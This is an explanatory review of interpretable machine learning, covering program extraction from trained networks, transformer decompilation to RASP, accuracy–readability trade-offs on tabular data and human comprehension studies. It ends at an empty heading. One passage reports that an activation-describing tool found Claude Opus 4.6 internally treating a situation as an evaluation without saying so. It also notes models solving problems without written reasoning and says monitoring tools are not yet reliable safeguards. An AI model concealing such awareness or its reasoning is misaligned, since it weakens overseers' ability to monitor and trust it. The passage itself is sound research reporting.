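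Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers and rounded the programs' outputs. Accuracy was 1.00 on 20 tasks, 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on checking brackets, 0.67 on dividing binary numbers by 3 and 0.02 on simulating magnetic dynamics. On the last two, the extracted programs' errors were almost the same size as the networks' own training errors, so the problem was again in training rather than translation. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from a different type of network, also scored 1.00 on those 20 tasks and on binary addition. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

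They also added five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot handle: a moving average, the height of a falling object, two other kinds of drop, and a swing that gradually dies down. The typical error was below 0.01 on all five.

The restrictions on a network also affect which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic units, it learned to point to the larger number and copy it. Extra capacity made the programs longer, because several heads often learned the same job. In one large network, a penalty on the output weights cut the program for adding the last two numbers from 78 lines to 22.

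### Tasks that combine many positions

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design is less powerful than a transformer. Each head fetches one number and each unit usually combines two, so a task that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input grows. For example, if each layer could only combine pairs, combining 8 numbers would take three layers and combining 1,000 would take ten. A small network failed to learn the parity of three bits with two-input units but succeeded with three-input units. The original Transformer Programs face a similar difficulty. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for adding n-digit numbers uses n + 2 layers, although a shallower solution may exist.

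The Discrete Transformer learned the running parity of a whole sequence, but two features of the setup made the task easier. For such tasks, the model receives its earlier outputs as well as the inputs, so it only has to combine the latest total with one new bit. The sequences also had a fixed length of ten. The published program for running totals modulo 3 finds the next input by reading exactly nine positions back. With 12 inputs, the next input would be 11 positions back, so the program would read the wrong value.

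Another approach is to search for a program directly, without training a network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* for C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. Their method makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that fit the examples better. An automatic checker can then test the program's properties, such as whether it always agrees with another program. Finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each test problem. But no C-RASP program can determine, for strings of any length, whether the number of a's is even.

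All these methods require researchers to choose a restricted network or language in advance. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead starts with transformers trained in the usual way.

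## Can a program be recovered from an ordinary trained network?

Researchers have recovered programs from ordinary networks, but so far only from small ones that each learned a single, well-defined task. The 2024 method MIPS works on recurrent networks, and a 2026 method works on transformers.

### From a recurrent network to Python

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a short list of numbers, called its hidden state, as a memory, and uses the same weights at every step to calculate the next state and an output. MIPS, which Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced, turns such a network into code in five steps:

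1. Train networks of different sizes on examples of the task, and keep the smallest one that solves it.
2. Simplify the weights. Stretching, rotating or shifting the hidden state makes no difference to the outputs if the other weights compensate, and MIPS uses this freedom to turn many weights into zeros and other whole numbers.
3. Record the hidden states on many inputs. If they fall on a regular grid, number the grid points, so that every state becomes one or more integers.
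4. List the next state and output for each combination of current state and input. The resulting table describes a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states.
5. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table, and write them out as a Python loop.

Suppose a network has learned to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. The state it needs to remember is the carry:

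| Current carry | Both digits are 0 | One digit is 1 | Both digits are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 0, carry 0 | write 1, carry 0 | write 0, carry 1 |
| 1 | write 1, carry 0 | write 0, carry 1 | write 1, carry 1 |

Two formulas cover the whole table. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three values (the carry and the two digits) are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 011 and 001, the program writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, then writes 1, which gives 100. People use the same procedure on paper, and MIPS recovered it from a trained network.

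Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that recurrent networks can learn. It solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did not. GPT-4 solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved the other 19. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is mainly of historical interest. But MIPS does not learn from human-written code, so it could not have solved the tasks by reproducing a memorized standard algorithm.

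The third step is the most fragile because there is no table to read off if the hidden states spread out continuously. Transformers need a different approach in any case, because they can attend to every earlier position at once instead of passing one small state along the sequence.

### Translating a transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* first translates the whole network into a program, however long, and then shortens it. The target language, D-RASP, keeps RASP's `select` and `aggregate` operations but allows any table of relevance scores and takes weighted averages, as real attention heads do. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself.

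A transformer adds these two kinds of information together, so an attention head that compares two positions is comparing one sum with another. The translation multiplies this out, just as (a + b)(c + d) becomes ac + ad + bc + bd. One head's comparison becomes four `select` lines: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The head then produces two new variables, an average of the tokens it attended to and an average of their positions. The next layer can compare any of these variables with any other, so the program grows very quickly. For networks with four heads in each layer, the researchers' formula gives these lengths:

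| Layers | Variables by the last layer | Lines of D-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The translation must also handle layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's spread. The spread depends on all the contributions to the list together, so the program can't process them one by one. With a fixed divisor, it could, since (6 + 4)/2 equals 6/2 + 4/2. The researchers prove that if using fixed divisors leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, some D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the network. In practice, they train the divisors and accept a small difference in behaviour. Earlier work showed that language models can adapt to fixed divisors with little loss of performance.

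### Cutting the program down

Most lines in the full translation have little or no effect on the answer. Causal pruning finds the ones that matter by intervening in the network. It gives each connection a gate. Closing the gate replaces the information that normally flows through the connection with a constant, which is the same for every input. If the network's outputs hardly change, the connection was not needed. An optimiser trains all the gates and constants together to minimise

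(difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ × (expected number of connections kept).

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With λ = 0.001, removing 50 connections is worthwhile if it raises the divergence by less than 0.05. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program.

Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and layers, continues with individual paths through the network, and ends with individual comparisons inside each head. Each connection between heads or layers represents many lines of code, so pruning these connections first avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

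The remaining lines still contain tables of learned numbers. The researchers try to replace each table with a named operation from a small library, such as `k==q` (attend to positions where the two values match), `k==q-1` (attend to the previous position) or uniform selection (attend to everything equally). They keep a replacement only if the program still matches the network well enough. This worked for 34% of `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the feed-forward operations. For the rest, a reader has to study a grid of numbers or a set of sample inputs and outputs.

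The last step is to measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program's answer matches the network's in every token. The researchers call a decompilation successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and they report the shortest program that reaches this level. Their final programs averaged 95%. These programs are better evidence of how a network works than a distilled imitation would be, because each surviving line began as part of the network's own calculation. However, a successful program can still give a different answer from the network on up to one input in ten.

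### What the programs look like

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The researchers trained a network with one layer and another with four layers, whose full translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which amount to:

`a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)`
`logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))`
`prediction = softmax(logits1)`

The empty brackets mean that the program attends to every position equally, so line 1 calculates each character's share of the string. Line 2 uses these shares as the scores for the possible answers. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, and the program outputs the most probable character. Leaving out the markers at the start and end of the string, the shares for "babcb" are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so the program answers b.

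Another network learned to copy a sequence in which no token appears twice. Its program first labels each position with the token before it:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | start marker | 14 | 23 |

To continue the copy, the program finds the position whose label matches the token it has just written, and writes the token at that position. After writing 14, it finds the label 14 and writes 23, then finds the label 23 and writes 6. A special rule makes it begin with the first token, and a small bias towards the end marker makes it stop once there is nothing left to copy. If 14 appeared twice, two positions would have the label 14 and the program could not determine which to use. Researchers call this two-step lookup an induction head. Friedman and colleagues' restricted network also learned it, but this network had no such restrictions.

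Some programs contain tricks that a programmer might not think of. One network learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Uniform attention gives each symbol's share of the string but not its count, so the program uses the start marker, which appears exactly once, as its unit. After "(()", the marker makes up a quarter of the string, opening brackets a half and closing brackets a quarter. The difference between the brackets' shares equals the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the marker's share.

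### Which networks could be decompiled?

The researchers trained all the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules, such as the nested brackets. The table covers the network that generalised best on each task or language.

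| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers expected this pattern because earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. A program such as the frequency counter does the same thing at every position, so it works at any length, while a collection of rules of thumb may work only at the lengths seen in training. They conclude that networks that fail to generalise probably contain no short program, and describe the failed decompilations as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method.

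The networks that could not be decompiled usually still had many connections after pruning, even when the researchers kept the original layer normalisation. Fixed divisors therefore can't be the only reason the method failed.

But the test is also harder for networks that do not generalise, because a program has to match the network at all lengths up to 150, including those where the network makes unpredictable mistakes. The researchers took six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor at the longest ones, and tried again to decompile them, this time matching them only up to 50 tokens. They succeeded for three of the six. Those three networks evidently contained reasonably simple programs for short inputs, although the programs could not explain the mistakes on longer ones.

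The method failed on five formal languages even though the networks generalised perfectly. In one, brackets nest at most three deep. The method recovered similar programs for depths of 2, 4 and 12, so it would be surprising if the network for depth 3 worked completely differently. The method failed at depth 3 because the network did not tolerate fixed divisors, and it probably missed a short program. Theory predicts failure on another of the five, because C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express the rule. The network may have scored perfectly on that language because the test was easy.

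The researchers also trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s or 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Copying without repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 |
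| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 |

The link between generalising and being decompilable is strong, but some networks generalised and could not be decompiled, and a few were decompiled although they did not generalise. The first row also shows that different wiring can carry out the same program, since the ten networks had seven different patterns of connections after pruning but all produced the same code.

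In a snapshot taken shortly before the copying network finished training, the network was right on 99.9% of inputs at the training lengths and 81% of the longest inputs, but the method could not decompile it. The snapshot probably already contained most of the lookup program that the method recovered from the finished network. Successful decompilation is good evidence that a network contains a short program, but failure is therefore only weak evidence against one.

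### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Some researchers think these small networks are examples of a general pattern, and that deep learning works because training in effect searches for compact algorithms that explain the data. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal learner that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out that search, but these researchers hypothesize that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights, finds similar solutions in a practical amount of time.

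The best-known evidence comes from networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs but got most of the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. The researchers examined its weights and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2. To choose an answer c for the sum of a and b, the network adds up terms of the form

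cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, while for wrong answers the terms tend to cancel out.

The network could have fit the training data equally well by memorising the pairs or by calculating with angles, so something other than fit must have favoured calculation. Supporters of the hypothesis think training favours compact procedures. They also point to image classifiers, in which Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) traced a car detector back to simpler detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Networks reuse such parts for many categories, much as programmers reuse functions.

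One objection is that the hypothesis can easily become trivial. Every network is a program in the broad sense, and the D-RASP theorem supplies an exact one for any GPT-2-style transformer that tolerates fixed divisors. A 16-million-line program is no evidence that training favours short ones. The hypothesis is informative only if trained networks contain much shorter programs than they need to. Researchers have shown this mainly for tasks already known to have short solutions, and they may also be more likely to find and publish mechanisms that are easy to understand.

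Training doesn't reliably find short programs even where they exist, as Friedman and colleagues' experiments with reversing a sequence showed. Checking parity, or whether a string contains an even number of 1s, takes a finite-state machine with just two states. Yet the best ordinary transformer in the decompilation study scored 93.9% on parity at the training lengths and only 63.2% on the longest inputs. Supporters can reasonably reply that parity is simple for a recurrent network but not for a transformer, which has to process the whole string in a fixed number of layers. But then a program's length in Python is a poor predictor of whether a given network will learn it. Supporters still need a measure of simplicity that fits each type of network, and a proof that gradient descent favours solutions that are simple by that measure.

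### What is unknown about large language models

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* makes its claim only for small models and simple tasks. The networks had at most four layers and represented positions in an older way than most current language models do. A full translation of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 6 × 10³² lines by the same formula as before. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it helps only if a small part of the network can reproduce its behaviour. The researchers think this is unlikely for a whole language model, because its training data cover so many facts and kinds of text. A language model might still contain short programs for particular jobs. Researchers have found induction heads, which work like the copying program above, in real language models,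 but the decompilation method has not yet been tested on them.

Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind now focus less on complete explanations of models. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither change shows that large models contain no readable programs. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for Anthropic's change, including the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the growing ability of models to solve problems without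 writing out their reasoning.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. Such a description can show what information is present at one point in a calculation. Unlike a D-RASP program, it does not show how the model will use that information, and a reader cannot run it on a new input to check whether it gives the same answer as the model. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not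 yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle in an early image classifier to its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary design improvements that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a reader who understands each neuron would still have to work out what billions of connections do together. Similarly, the readable features in Poesia and Sampaio's chess models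 did not make the full models easy to follow.

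## How much accuracy does readability cost?

Researchers disagree about whether choosing a readable program over a black box means accepting more mistakes. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning. People who can read a model can also notice and correct faults in the data, which may make the next version more accurate. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well.

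The opposing view is that limiting a model's complexity can reduce its accuracy. A limit of ten tests per decision permits every tree that a limit of three does, and many more, so the best tree under the looser limit fits the training data at least as well. It can still do worse on new cases, because a larger class offers more ways to fit noise, but this risk shrinks as the amount of data grows. Two surveys, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) and *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), acknowledge that complex models are not automatically more accurate, but predict a trade-off where the true relationship is complex and there are enough data to learn it. The dispute is mostly about how many real tasks meet those two conditions.

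### The Rashomon argument

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to explain why simple models so often do well. Their explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the models within a chosen margin of the best score. Combined with later work on noise, the argument has four steps:

1. The features in a table usually determine the outcome only in part. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently.
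2. This randomness narrows the differences between models, so more of them fall within the margin.
3. If simple models are spread widely enough among the complex ones, a large Rashomon set will contain at least one of them.
4. A simple class offers fewer ways to fit accidents in the data, so the simple model's training score is a better guide to new cases.

A short calculation shows how the second step works. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share e of cases if every label were correct, and chance reverses a share ρ of the labels. Its measured error is then

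e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e,

so noise multiplies every gap between two models by 1 − 2ρ. The table compares a perfect complex model with a short rule list that is wrong 3% of the time.

| Labels reversed | Complex model's error | Rule list's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 10% | 12.4% | 2.4 points |
| 25% | 25% | 26.5% | 1.5 points |
| 40% | 40% | 40.6% | 0.6 points |

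With a margin of two points, the rule list is outside the Rashomon set in the first two rows and inside it in the last two.

Semenova and colleagues tested trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. On every dataset, the best model's training error fell at first and then levelled off. Beyond that point, larger classes contained a smaller share of good models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives conditions under which good models make up a larger share of shallow trees than of deep ones, and reports the same pattern on 19 datasets. Based on these findings, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on a dataset as a quick check. If the methods get similar scores, the dataset's Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

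The third step is the weakest. To prove that a simple model exists, Semenova and colleagues have to assume that simple models approximate complex ones well, and this can fail even when the data are noisy. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of ten features are present, and all combinations are equally common. A tree that makes at most nine tests always leaves at least one feature unchecked, so it is right only half the time. If 25% of the labels are then flipped at random, the best model has an error of 25%, but every such tree still has an error of 50%. Also, "simple" in these proofs means "from a smaller class", and people may not be able to read the models in that class.

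The first step fails where labels are reliable. People rarely disagree about a clearly handwritten digit, so a two-point accuracy gap there consists of real mistakes. Noise also depends on which variables the data include. A patient's outcome may look random given age and blood pressure but become more predictable once a scan is added. Simple and complex models that tie on the original data might still differ with the scan.

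Even where the argument succeeds, a margin of one percentage point in accuracy amounts to 10,000 decisions for a lender with a million applications. The simple model may also be hard to find. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even large Rashomon sets, with a margin of five percentage points, make up around 10⁻³⁷% of the models searched.

### Models that people read as graphs

Much of the evidence that readability costs little comes from generalised additive models (GAMs), which are not readable programs in the usual sense. A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

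prediction = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ).

A reader can see from the graph of each curve how, for example, predicted risk changes with age. GAMs are decomposable in Lipton's terms because each part has a meaning, but few people could work out a prediction by hand from twenty graphs.

GAMs can also miss patterns that a short rule list captures. In the bank's eight loan applications, applicants 1 and 5 differ only in loan size, as do applicants 4 and 8, but the bank approves the large loan in the first pair and the small loan in the second. A GAM's single curve for loan size cannot raise the score for a large loan in one pair and lower it in the other. Many modern GAMs therefore add terms for pairs of features, shown as coloured maps. A model with 20 features then has 20 curves and up to 190 maps.

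Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 tabular datasets. The common models were decision trees, linear models and five black boxes (random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks). The researchers tuned every model and used cross-validation, for 68,500 runs in total. Half of the datasets required yes-or-no predictions and half required numerical ones, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data, because GAMs can be about as accurate as black boxes. This supports Rudin's view of tabular data, but it does not show that a rule list or a small tree would do as well as a GAM.

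*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark with 51 tabular datasets, gives a clearer idea of how large the gap is. Its Elo ratings work as in chess, so a model with a 240-point lead over another is expected to beat it on about 80% of datasets. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than each model's, on average.

| Model | Type | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
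| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | GAM with pairs | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

These are relative figures. If the best method's error on some dataset were 10%, a model that fell short by 14.4% would have an error of 11.7%, and one that fell short by 8.3% would have an error of 10.9%. EBM is usually less accurate than LightGBM, but often by an amount that many users could accept, while the simpler linear model falls short by much more.

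Dimitriadis and colleagues' GAM, which uses curves and pairs of features, came 11th of 29 models on 100 regression datasets. It came 7th of 32 on both binary and multiclass classification. They also cut regions out of 22 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing regions. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22, although two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage. Smooth curves may therefore help on data unlike the training data. But some of the learned curves rise and fall sharply where there are no data, and a reader could mistake these bends for real patterns.

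### Choosing among readable models

Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of readable models, using 137 datasets for predicting numbers and 79 for predicting yes-or-no answers. They made up to 50 attempts to find good settings for each method on each dataset, and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six. They did not include black boxes such as boosted trees, so their results show how accuracy differs among readable models, but not how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model over a black box.

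For predicting numbers, the loss of accuracy was substantial. EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, a neural GAM and polynomials with a penalty on extra terms, while decision trees and linear models did worse. The difference between EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, so a short formula could often compete with a large set of graphs. But symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets. More search time did not help, and the formulas stayed very short, so Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing among them penalised complexity too heavily. The decline on larger datasets fits the critics' prediction that restrictions reduce accuracy more as data accumulate.

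For yes-or-no answers, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Among models of the same form, greater readability mainly required more computing time and only slightly reduced accuracy. Optimal trees from GOSDT were much smaller than greedy ones and only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train.

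### Who supplies the features?

The loss in accuracy also depends on the kind of input. The rule list for predicting new charges was about as accurate as COMPAS, and the program that recognises when mice sniff each other did nearly as well as a neural network. But RuleChef's rules missed far more of the personal information in court decisions than a neural network did. LeaPR came fairly close to a neural network on pictures of clothes, but only by combining too many trees for anyone to follow.

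The defendants' records and the mouse data already contained useful quantities, such as the number of prior offences or the distance between two animals. A language model had to write patterns or functions to extract such quantities from the text and the pictures.

Meaningful features make such a difference because they do part of the calculation in advance. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who missed at least three of the last twelve monthly payments. If the table has a column for the number of missed payments, a model needs only one test to express this policy. If it has a separate yes-or-no column for each month, a rule set needs 220 rules, one for every possible group of three months. Someone who limited the rule set to ten rules would conclude that readability greatly reduces accuracy, even though adding the count column would fix the problem. A Python program could count the missed payments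 from the monthly columns, so the loss of accuracy also depends on the language.

Images and raw sensor readings are harder for readable programs because a single number in them means very little. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the left, a rule about a particular pixel may stop working, although the digit is the same. Readable programs for such data usually work on input that a person or another system has already interpreted. The seizure score 2HELPS2B relies on a person or another system to recognise patterns in a recording of brain activity. DiSciPLE's programs for satellite images call a neural network to find roads and buildings. A racing program needed only two sensors partly because one already reported the car's position on the track. The readable part may lose little accuracy in these cases, but it doesn't do the difficult step of interpreting the raw data.

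### Comparisons that mislead

A readable model can look good because its competitor is weak. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tested both types of model, on 430 datasets in total. Neither type was consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features. But half of the datasets whose size was reported had no more than about 1,400 examples, and 70% of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer. For the 35% of datasets with enough detail to count the network's parameters, the median count was 21. Matching such a small network is little evidence that a readable model would match a modern one.

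Comparisons with black boxes also go out of date. The best models for tables are now tabular foundation models, neural networks that are pretrained on many tables and use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels. According to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, they won about 83% of 189 classification tasks against boosted trees and tuned neural networks. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that such models also lead the current TabArena ranking. Kruschel and colleagues tested older kinds of black boxes, so a GAM that matched those could still be less accurate than the best current model.

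Poor settings can make readable models less accurate too. An earlier study found that the neural GAM could outperform EBM, but Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often better. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which prevented EBM from using pairs of features.

A model described as "readable" can still be very complex. Billa and colleagues count polynomials among their interpretable methods, but a second-degree polynomial in 20 features can have 230 terms besides the constant. The training penalty removes some of these terms, but the rest may still fill a page.

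Percentages can also understate how much accuracy a simple model loses. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose that always guessing the most common answer gives an error rate of 40%, and a complex model reduces it to 10%. A simple model that achieves 90% of this reduction has an error rate of 13%, so it makes 30% more mistakes than the complex model.

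Finally, benchmarks often combine several versions of each model. *Position* (2026) notes that TabArena's designers consider this essential for showing what a model can do, and the ratings in the table above include it. But several combined decision trees are much harder to read than one, so someone who needs a single readable model should compare that model with the strongest black box, combined or not. A single tuned EBM is rated 1236 on TabArena, 296 points behind the combined version of LightGBM, while the combined EBM is 240 points behind.

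## Do people understand the programs that machines learn?

Comparisons of accuracy treat rule lists, trees and formulas as readable because of their form. Only experiments can show whether people understand them. In 1988 the machine learning researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning, and the highest grade depends on human readers. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them as follows:

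- *Weak:* the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- *Strong:* the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- *Ultra-strong:* the system also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who have studied only the data.

Most machine learning meets the weak criterion, and systems that learn logic programs also meet the strong one. To test the ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton and colleagues propose that some people briefly study a learned program and others study only the training examples. Both groups then classify new cases without looking back. Later studies call the difference the explanatory effect:

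effect = (average score after studying the program) − (average score after studying the examples).

The effect is positive if the program helped and negative if it did harm. This test is stricter than simulatability, because someone who can trace a program line by line may still remember nothing useful once it is taken away.

### Applying a rule that people could not find

Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive science students who knew the programming language Prolog. The students read about an invented chemistry in which a hidden rule determined the results of experiments. The rule had the same structure as "grandparent", but nothing in the material revealed this. Metagol, an inductive logic programming (ILP) system, had learned the rule from the same examples.

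First, 22 of the students tried to work out the rule for themselves. Only one succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After they read Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Practice can't explain most of this gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

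The low first score may exaggerate the benefit. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points on those alone. Some students presumably gave no answer instead of guessing. Even so, the experiment shows that a rule that is hard to discover can be fairly easy to apply, although this program had only four lines and its readers already knew the language.

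### Names and new concepts

An earlier experiment by the same team examined what makes a logic program hard to understand. Seventy-eight students answered seven questions about each of four programs for family relations. Each program had the uninformative name `p`, and the students also had to suggest a meaningful one.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
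|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised a relation scored higher on every program. But asking them to think of a name before they answered the questions did not help, so recognition may be a sign of understanding rather than its cause. "Ancestor" was the hardest program because it is recursive. It is also short, so its number of lines would not have predicted its difficulty.

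Some versions included an invented predicate, `p1`, which meant "parent". It shortened "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three but did not improve scores in general. The only sign of a benefit was weak (p = 0.09) and appeared for "great-grandparent" among students who saw meaningless names throughout and had not yet tried to name the program.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied more directly how much harder new concepts make rules to use. They wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For each rule set, participants had to work out a recommendation, check a suggested one, and decide if changing one fact would affect whether the suggestion was right. The researchers varied the number and length of the lines, the number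 of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared.

New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in all three tasks and for both food and medicine. A closely related paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports that extra lines and new concepts slowed readers much more than repetition did. Participants also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept used in the next.

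The bank in the loan example could define "doubtful" as "large or with a missed payment", then write "refuse if doubtful". This shortens the rule, but the reader has to remember the definition. DreamCoder makes the same trade-off whenever it adds a function to its library. A shorter program can therefore be harder to read, unless readers already know the concepts it defines. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which recognisable intermediate predicates sometimes helped people work out a program's output faster.

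### Form, size and noticing mistakes

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which form of model is easiest to read. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which people answered questions about rule sets faster and more accurately than questions about rule lists. With rule sets, they were also three times as accurate when describing a class in their own words. One likely reason is that the lines of a rule list depend on one another. In a 2011 experiment on credit scoring, however, people did best with decision tables, which lay out the combinations of conditions in a grid. In another study from the same year, people rated decision trees as more understandable than rules.

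Larger models are usually harder to follow. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model that predicted house prices, varying its size and whether people could see how it worked. People predicted the model's output less accurately when it was larger or a black box. But seeing how the model worked did not make them better at noticing its mistakes.

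This matters because people often want readable models to help them catch errors. Someone busy following a calculation may pay less attention to whether the result is sensible. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of decision aids for doctors, which found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led doctors to rely on the system too much. With short explanations or none, doctors avoided relying on it too much but trusted it less. These experiments concern individual predictions. An auditor who reads a whole model before anyone uses it has a different task, and might still find a faulty rule such as the one that gave asthma patients a low risk of death.

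### When a correct explanation does harm

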